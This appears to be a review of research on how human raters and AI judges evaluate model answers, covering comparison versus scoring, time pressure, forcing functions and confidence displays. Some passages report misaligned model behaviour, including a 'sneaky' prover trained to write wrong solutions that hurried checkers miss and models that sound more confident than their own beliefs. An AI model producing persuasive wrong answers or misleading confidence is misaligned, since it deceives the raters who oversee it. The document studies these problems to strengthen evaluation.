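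It is unclear from Bansal and colleagues' study whether scoring or comparing favoured accuracy. They write in their abstract that people scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. But in an example in the main text, the raters who compared chose an answer because it was dense, while those who scored marked it down for being dense. Their explanation rests on comments about a few pairs. Average length also made no clear difference in either format, so the study can't show that comparing protects raters from wordy wrong answers.

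Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided one of these problems by having the same 33 people use both formats. The participants, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored answers from 1 to 5 and at another time chose between them. A person's scores and choices led to the same verdict for 60% of pairs and to opposite verdicts for 12%. Two people using the same format agreed about as often, 59% of the time for choices and 54% for scores.

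The researchers suggest that the two formats may measure different things. That is possible, but no participant used the same format twice, so the mismatch may partly come from people changing their minds. Agreement between raters was similar in both formats, so the study doesn't support the assumption that choices are less noisy than scores. Participants also had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant, and asking about correctness might have produced different results.

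The format had a clearer effect when Bansal and colleagues tested trained reward models. They trained one on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices between two answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model. People either compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model or scored both. When people compared answers, the choice-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored them, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could therefore see a larger improvement than they would if they tested with scores.

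### Does marking errors matter more than comparing?

A rater can also mark individual mistakes, either in one answer or in two answers side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with professional translators, who judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German machine translations.

The translators worked in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and said which was better, or that the two were about the same, without marking errors. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

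| | One translation | Two side by side |
|---|---|---|
| With error marking | Chinese–English 0.22, English–German 0.23 | Chinese–English 0.25, English–German 0.36 |
| Without error marking | Not tested | Chinese–English 0.24, English–German 0.24 |

Comparing two translations without marking errors produced about the same agreement as marking errors in one translation. Doing both produced the most agreement, but the margin was wide only for English–German. No raters scored a single translation without marking errors, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of comparing from the effect of marking errors. But it suggests that seeing two translations helps more when raters also have to mark errors.

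The largest change was in the consistency of the marks. Two translations of a sentence often contain the same faulty words, and a translator who marks them in one should also mark them in the other. For Chinese–English, translators did so for 26.8% of shared errors when they saw one translation at a time and 67.5% when they saw both together. For English–German, the figures were 45.1% and 78.7%.

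Practice or new habits may explain some of this gain, because the translators marked single translations in 2023, for another project, and did the side-by-side work in 2024. In support of this, consistency in the side-by-side format also rose for pairs of translations that had not appeared together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the translators' standards in general. If practice is responsible instead, the effect of seeing both translations at once is closer to the remaining difference of 16 to 21 points.

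Consistency also doesn't guarantee that translators caught more errors, because missing an error in both translations doesn't change the consistency figure. However, translators did mark more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations when they saw two at once. Some of the increase came from relabelling style and terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found that many of the accuracy errors had no mark at all in the earlier round. The English–German translations showed no similar increase.

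Song and colleagues had no gold label, so nobody knows how many of the extra marks were correct. If most were, the second translation probably revealed mistakes that are hard to see in the first. A smooth English sentence looks fine until another version gives a different meaning. If both answers had the same mistake, comparing them would not reveal it. Asking an AI to argue for two opposing answers deliberately creates a similar contrast.

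Error marking also lets raters record that the winning answer contains a major factual error, which they can't do by only choosing a winner. But raters have to notice the error first, and workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors in assertive answers.

Song and colleagues estimate that comparing two translations without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations. For a project focused mainly on factual errors, a compromise would be to ask raters which answer they prefer and whether each answer contains a serious mistake.

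### AI judges and answers with surface appeal

The evidence against comparing answers comes mainly from AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer each of four open models preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, while keeping its facts and mistakes the same, and the judges evaluated the pair again.

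When the judges compared the answers directly, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewritten answer overtook the other in about 9%. The three kinds of rewriting had almost identical effects.

This gap probably exaggerates how well scoring resists a change of style. In a separate test on pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the judges' scores tied for 85–93% of pairs. Direct comparisons tied for only 2–7%, although the judges could have declared a tie. A tie was the right result here, so this counts in favour of scoring. But if scores often tie on other questions too, a rewrite that makes an answer look slightly better may never register as a switch, and a low switch rate could partly reflect a failure to tell answers apart.

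Tripathi and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which one answer was actually better. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions, such as the number of paragraphs, that software could check. One answer followed all three, and the other broke at least one. With the tone unchanged, the two larger judges usually preferred the better answer, whether they compared the two answers or scored each separately. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, the judges became much less accurate at comparing, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy at scoring barely changed.

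Ties can't explain this result, because a judge that gave both answers the same score would not have ranked the better one higher. The result is therefore better evidence than the 35% and 9% figures, although it covers only assertiveness, only two judges and only formatting. A judge can check whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another answer. A second answer may help more with subtle factual errors, because it can reveal that something is in dispute.

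*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness and also showed when comparing helps. It tested AI judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 trap pairs, in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked impressive but didn't follow it. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human labels.

| AI judge | Trap pairs: scoring | Trap pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Ordinary pairs: comparing |
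|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge in the table did better with scoring than with comparing on the trap pairs, but worse on the ordinary ones. Ties may have lowered the scoring results on the ordinary pairs, but they don't explain the whole difference. Comparing was still ahead (93.9% against 90.2% for GPT-4o) on another set of ordinary pairs, where the researchers used finer scores and the labels included no ties.

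The disadvantage on trap pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. All of these models are now old. The trend suggests that stronger judges may be less vulnerable, at least to traps of this difficulty, but it doesn't show how they would handle wrong answers from equally strong models.

The judges often noticed the flaw in the worse answer and still chose it. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In one case, the user asked for a witty headline that summarised an article about spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that one headline could seem exaggerated and too informal, but still picked it.

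Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge write comments on each answer without seeing the other, then read both answers with these comments and pick one. On the trap pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

To check whether writing the comments was enough, the researchers had the judges comment on each answer separately while both were visible. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reached only 37.6%, so most of its gain came from seeing the answers one at a time. On ordinary pairs, the method lowered accuracy by about 3 points for two of the four judges in the table, compared with plain comparison.

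### Would people fall into the same trap?

The results for people and AI judges are compatible. People did better when they compared circles, distances and legal documents than when they scored them one at a time, but no one had designed those items to make the worse option look better. AI judges also did better by comparing when the pairs were ordinary. They did worse by comparing only when the weaker answer had extra surface appeal, and none of the human studies tested that condition under both formats.

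There are reasons to expect people to share the weakness. Jeong and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on psychological research from the 1970s finding that people often simplify complex choices by attending to only a few features. If two answers are long and technical, tone and layout are the easiest features to compare. The sycophancy experiment by Sharma and colleagues can't show whether comparing answers fools people more often than scoring them one at a time, because its raters never scored the same answers separately.

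There are also reasons to doubt that human raters behave like the AI judges. The AI judges' scores were unusually fine-grained, because in most of these tests the researchers averaged the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A person picks one number, and their standard for a 5 may change during the day. When two answers disagree, a person can also look up the fact, whereas these AI judges had only the text.

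To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to score or compare the same answers. Each answer would need a verified label of right or wrong, and some wrong answers would have to be more persuasive than the right ones. The study would also need pairs in which both answers are wrong, because a forced choice makes even a careful rater pick a wrong answer.

Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious design would show the rater one answer at a time, ask whether each is correct, and then ask which is better. This follows the logic of PRePair and also records when both answers are wrong. It takes longer than asking only for a preference, and nobody appears to have tested whether it helps people as much as it helped the weaker AI judges.

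## Do time limits, delays and forced first judgements change what raters catch?

In randomised experiments, people followed wrong AI advice more often when they could see a clock, and less often after a pause or after giving their own answer first. They were solving puzzles or choosing ingredients, not rating AI answers. The main studies of hurried checking gave everyone the same short time limit, so they don't measure how many more errors people would have caught with more time.

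### Why timing might matter

A project can cap the time per item, delay AI help, or require raters to record their own verdict before the help appears.

Raters who don't have time to check everything have to judge by something quicker, such as an answer's tone. A time limit may also strengthen anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) draws on research that explains anchoring as a trade-off in which each further adjustment takes time and effort, so people stop early. Under time pressure they stop even earlier, so if they saw an AI's answer first, their final judgement ends up closer to it.

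A delay gives people time to form their own answer and compare it with the AI's, but they may not use the time to think. Requiring a first verdict makes them commit to an answer, which may make them curious when the AI disagrees. But they could also become attached to their answer and ignore a correct warning.

In most of the experiments below, people answered a question while an AI suggested an answer. Rating projects could do something similar by asking raters to solve the question before they see the answer under review. They could also ask raters to judge that answer before an AI assistant comments on it, but the experiments are less direct evidence for this.

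### Short limits that applied to everyone

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a short time limit to find questions that people could not answer by skimming. Their paper, *QuALITY*, introduced the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Workers first read a question and its four options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button to reveal the passage, which disappeared after 40 seconds, and had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In separate sessions without a time limit, workers read a whole passage and answered 20 questions about it.

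Workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly with the time limit, where guessing would give 25%. Without the limit, 91.2% of their answers matched the gold label. The 91.2% is slightly inflated because those answers helped to set the gold label, but the majority vote of three new readers reached 93.5% on a sample of passages.

Both kinds of session drew on the same pool of 45 workers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to them, and the sessions differed in more than time. Even so, a 43-point gap is hard to explain without the time limit, since few people can find a subtle answer in 5,000 tokens in under a minute.

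Workers in the untimed sessions took about 50 to 60 minutes to answer 20 questions, or up to three minutes per question, which is close to the limit that Wen and colleagues set. They could work this quickly because they read each passage once and used it for 20 questions. A project with long source documents might therefore catch more errors by having each rater judge several answers about the same document, although nobody seems to have tested this.

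Accuracy under the time limit also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried workers got wrong. Pang and colleagues think the workers learned better ways to search the text. A pilot with new raters could therefore make a time limit look more harmful than it would be once raters had practice.

Short time limits may do less damage if answers are easy to check. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to write such answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). In their game, a large language model (the prover) writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one (the verifier) learns to predict which are right.

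The prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, provided they are right when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, so that it learns to resist tricks that worked before. They hoped that solutions clear enough for a small verifier trained this way would also be clear to people in a hurry.

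Researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution as true or false, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were right. People who ran out of time had to guess. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions. The helpful prover solved far more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

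This experiment shows that the way a model writes affects what hurried people can judge. It doesn't show the effect of the 45-second limit, because everyone worked under it. The main results also combine right and wrong solutions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false approvals.

The evidence on how well people catch sneaky solutions, which are wrong but written to look right, comes from a pilot with 10 raters and a one-minute limit. The raters labelled a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell as the model's training went on. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because the raters judged the training rounds in order over a month and could have improved with practice or grown tired. If the decline is real, the training that makes helpful solutions quick to check also teaches the model to write wrong solutions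 that raters miss in a quick check.

### Experiments that varied time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared people working with and without time pressure. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a list of logical rules to choose a medicine for each one. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw the recommendation immediately, while a second saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth received immediate advice, delayed advice or none, chosen at random for each alien.

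The clock put people under time pressure by counting down from 60 seconds for each alien and turning red at zero, but they could carry on after that.

In the more informative of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clock throughout or without it. Those who saw the recommendation at once followed bad advice more often when they had the clock (p = 0.008, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). With the clock, they also followed bad advice more often than people who answered before seeing the recommendation, but the two groups did not differ significantly without the clock.

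Average accuracy was similar in all the groups with AI help and did not reflect the change. However, the researchers' measure of over-reliance counts every agreement with a wrong or second-best recommendation, even when the person would have made the same choice alone.

In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. When they saw advice immediately, they followed bad advice in 51% of cases without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The comparison was weak partly because people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the clock disappeared. Raters who learn a task under a tight limit might also keep hurrying after the project relaxes it.

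In this experiment, people without AI help sped up from 63 to 41 seconds per puzzle when there was a clock, but their accuracy barely changed (58% without the clock, 59% with it). The group was small, so the experiment may have missed an effect on accuracy. Still, the result suggests that time pressure does more harm when people have an AI answer to rely on. This may not apply to a long article, where less time means reading less of the text.

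Other studies mostly agree. *Deciding Fast and Slow* includes two online experiments that varied how much time people had. According to Swaroop and colleagues, more time reduced anchoring and brought people's predictions closer to what they knew themselves. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured reliance on AI advice in pathology, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Participants' confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5), so they may not have noticed they were relying on the AI more. But the shift was small, and the scale doesn't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice.

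In a study by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues also describe, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Time pressure sometimes increased their reliance on the AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. One possible reason is that someone who has already answered can save time by sticking with that answer.

### Making people wait or answer first

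A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement. Clinicians have long used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time.

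In one design, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with two simpler ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong.

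| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Wait, answer first or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | Not reported | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 points and raised the share of right choices by 19 points, but people using them still did much worse than people who had never seen a suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for a first answer works better than making people wait. Only about 45 people used each design, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

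Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right (from roughly 72% to 67%). By this estimate, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong at least a fifth of the time. A project where false approvals matter more than lost right answers could still benefit at lower error rates.

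The same figures suggest that forcing made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad, as well as more likely to reject suggestions overall. If agreeing with the AI counts as approval, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The calculation uses rounded averages, so these values are only rough.

The benefit varied with "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole task right, including the replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were much better at finding the right ingredient with forcing.

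### Questions that make people think again

Raters often have to see the AI's work before they can judge it, so a forced step may have to come after they see it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written material such as a news summary and meeting minutes. Participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it for each of five tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

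Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked the feedback to see whether each participant had recognised the error.

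Over-reliance in this study meant accepting faulty work, so it is the same as false approval. Under-reliance meant rejecting sound work.

| Exercise | Participants | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an assumption | 45 | Lowest | Lowest |
| Ask "what if?" | 50 | Highest | Second highest |
| Both | 59 | In between | Second lowest |
| None | 60 | In between | Highest |

The assumptions group accepted significantly less faulty work than the what-if group (p = 0.008). No other difference in the table was statistically significant, including the differences from the control group. The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively, but these tests show only that it worked better than the what-if exercise.

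An analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy, at 33% compared with 52% for the control group. However, the researchers may have coded the outcome in reverse. In the raw results, people were less accurate on tasks with errors, but in this analysis they were more accurate on those tasks. If the coding is reversed, the adjusted results favour the assumptions exercise, though the paper's tests give conflicting results on whether its advantage over the control group is statistically significant.

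The choice of exercise seems to matter. Looking for an assumption directs people to what the AI took for granted, which may help them catch faults such as a missing step. Imagining what would happen if a step failed can take a lot of effort without revealing whether the step was sound. The study can't show whether recording a first verdict helps, because every group, including the control group, recorded one.

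### The cost in minutes, goodwill and pay

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every hundred items. In the alternating experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering before seeing the advice added less time than that, 17 seconds per puzzle or about 28 minutes per hundred, compared with seeing the advice at once. They also cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which the order made no difference to how long people took. Solving a hard mathematics problem before judging someone else's solution would probably add far more time.

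A project could save time by reserving the extra step for raters who need it. In both experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. A project might therefore be able to identify such raters by including a few early items with deliberately wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not find the task any harder. People also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Those who liked or trusted their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team that picks the interface its raters prefer could end up with the one that fools them most.

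Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said that the what-if exercise interrupted their thinking, and two said they would rather have no exercise in their everyday tools.

None of these experiments tested whether paying for accuracy helps. Kirchner and colleagues paid people for completing the work, while the Swaroop and Buçinca teams gave top performers a $3 bonus. Pang and colleagues paid hurried workers 20 cents for each correct answer, which made up nearly a third of their earnings, and the workers still got about half the questions wrong. The bonus didn't make up for the missing time, but nobody knows how the workers would have done without it. Finding out would require randomly assigning raters to flat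 pay or accuracy bonuses and giving both groups the same items.

Bonuses can also change how raters express doubt. Pang and colleagues encouraged workers to guess and did not penalise wrong answers, which made sense because they were testing how hard the questions were. In a rating project, the same scheme would discourage raters from choosing "I'm not sure", and they would approve some wrong answers by guessing.

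## Does showing the model's confidence help raters?

Raters who can't check everything could use the model's confidence to decide where to look. But in most experiments, signs of high confidence made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The best evidence that a display can reduce false approvals comes from answers that began with words like "I'm not sure, but", which seem to have made people check more. Nearly all of these studies tested people answering questions with AI help. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking trial, which included confidence displays, is an exception.

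### What the number means

A model's confidence can appear as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", hedging words in the answer, or highlighting on doubtful passages. People read these signs differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users, all under 30. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to.

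Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Out of 100 answers marked 90% confident, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are right, a rater who accepts them all approves 30 wrong answers while expecting about 10.

Calibration alone doesn't help a rater find the wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't distinguish one answer from another. Confidence is useful to the rater only if it tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If confidence follows the bell curves used to define d′, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

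A review of earlier results in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that models' AUCs on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well above chance but far from reliable. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

### Percentages and labels

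*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction, then chose between it and a simple AI model's prediction. Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people.

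Workers who saw the confidence figures switched to the model's prediction more often, and nearly all of the increase came when confidence was above 80%. At lower levels the figures made little difference, although workers seemed slightly warier when confidence was below 60%. Workers who saw the figures therefore put more trust in the more reliable predictions, but their final accuracy did not improve.

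Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the workers' mistakes with the model's. The workers also struggled with the cases the model was unsure about, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so knowing when to distrust it was of little use to them. Raters with expert knowledge or a search engine might benefit more. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (not the team that compared scores with choices) in which showing people the model's confidence as a number did improve their performance.

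Badly calibrated confidence figures do more harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the researchers varied the average confidence it displayed.

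| Average confidence shown | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Raising the average confidence figure by 20 points raised adoption of the AI's advice by almost 30 points, although the AI was no more accurate. People who saw inflated figures adopted significantly more wrong advice than those who saw calibrated ones, and only 26% of them noticed that the AI was overconfident. They recorded their own answers first, which reduced over-reliance in other experiments but did not fully protect them here. No group saw the advice without a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether a calibrated figure is better than none.

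In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. The warning made those with the overconfident AI stricter but no better at judging its advice. They followed less wrong advice than their counterparts in the first experiment, but they also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy gain was about the same (8.0 points).

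Warren and colleagues found a similar shift in leniency in a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

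People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers had the same averages, respectively, so an arbitrary sign of confidence changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers found no significant evidence that the confidence sign mattered less when the answer was wrong. Both effects were small, perhaps because people saw only one example and had nothing to decide. A low-confidence sign didn't alarm people much, since their average rating stayed above the middle of the scale.

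### Hedging words in the answer

A hedge is harder to overlook than a confidence figure below the text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers, with links, from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions.

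One group saw the answers unchanged. For the second group, half of the answers opened by expressing uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…"), and for the third, half opened by expressing it impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). Only the opening words changed, which avoids a problem in Hosking and colleagues' study, where the cautious answers also differed in content.

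| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

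Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to people following fewer wrong answers. The averages in the table can be used to check this roughly. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the rate of agreement with wrong answers should equal overall agreement minus accuracy plus 50 points. That gives about 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, while agreement with right answers stays around 95–98%. The averages are estimates from a statistical model, so combining them this way may not be exact, but they suggest that people both agreed with the AI less often and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

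The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers. The hedges more likely led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Yet they were about as accurate on the answers without hedges (73.6%) as on those with them (75.7%), so seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful in general. Raters with no time or permission to search might not benefit in the same way. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any group with AI and took less time.

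Small changes in wording can also change how much people rely on a hedged answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". The study's percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the values are rough. Still, a developer can't assume that phrases with similar meanings will affect raters in the same way.

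### What the model knows and what readers pick up

A hedge that followed the model's actual confidence would be more informative than a random one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information readers normally miss. They gave multiple-choice questions to two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to "true" and "false" when asked to check its own answer. People read the model's explanation, without seeing the calculated confidence, and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

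The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the people's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3. On the multiple-choice questions, the people also overestimated how often the models were right. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their errors that was missing from their ordinary explanations.

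In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone and length of explanations shown to 179 people. Each explanation described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or just a statement of the answer and how sure the model was. As expected, firmer wording made people more confident in the answer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation (AUC 0.54) than after the bare statement (0.57).

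Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the cases where the two matched, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer in which the model had low confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on ordinary explanations.

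This is the clearest sign that a confidence display can improve discrimination, but it comes from a simulation based on selected cases. Nobody in the study used an interface with matched wording throughout. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate either. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but not supply a better one. Raters who only have to approve or reject answers don't need to supply a better one, so they might benefit more than these participants did.

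### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which sentence is doubtful, so some interfaces highlight the uncertain parts. The results so far are mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one experiment in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers, so the effect seems to come at least partly from people becoming stricter.

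*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on single tokens, on stated relations and on the whole output. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marking relations did not raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. Marking relations or the whole output made people less confident in their final answers.

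*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything that isn't highlighted. Highlighting could therefore make raters less alert to the errors it misses.

Suggesting what raters can do about each uncertain passage may help them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) describes a tool that ranks uncertain passages and links each one to context and possible responses. Eighteen people used both this tool and plain confidence cues, and checked answers more efficiently with the tool. This doesn't establish that they approved fewer wrong answers than they would have without any cues.

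### Wrong answers that the model is sure about

A confidence display protects raters least when the model is confident and wrong. If the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75, and the scores for each group are normally distributed with equal variance, about one wrong answer in six will have higher confidence than the typical right answer. A rater who trusts the display will approve these errors more readily than one who sees no confidence score.

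Better estimates of uncertainty can't fully remove this problem. One common method has the model answer the same question several times and marks the claims that change. *SpanUQ* points out that if the model repeats a false claim every time, this method gives that claim its lowest uncertainty. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, the matching rule would likewise put "I am sure" in front of a wrong answer that the model was confident in.

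Models can also sound more confident than their own assessment of the facts would justify. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). An AI judge then flagged the answers that seemed designed to mislead.

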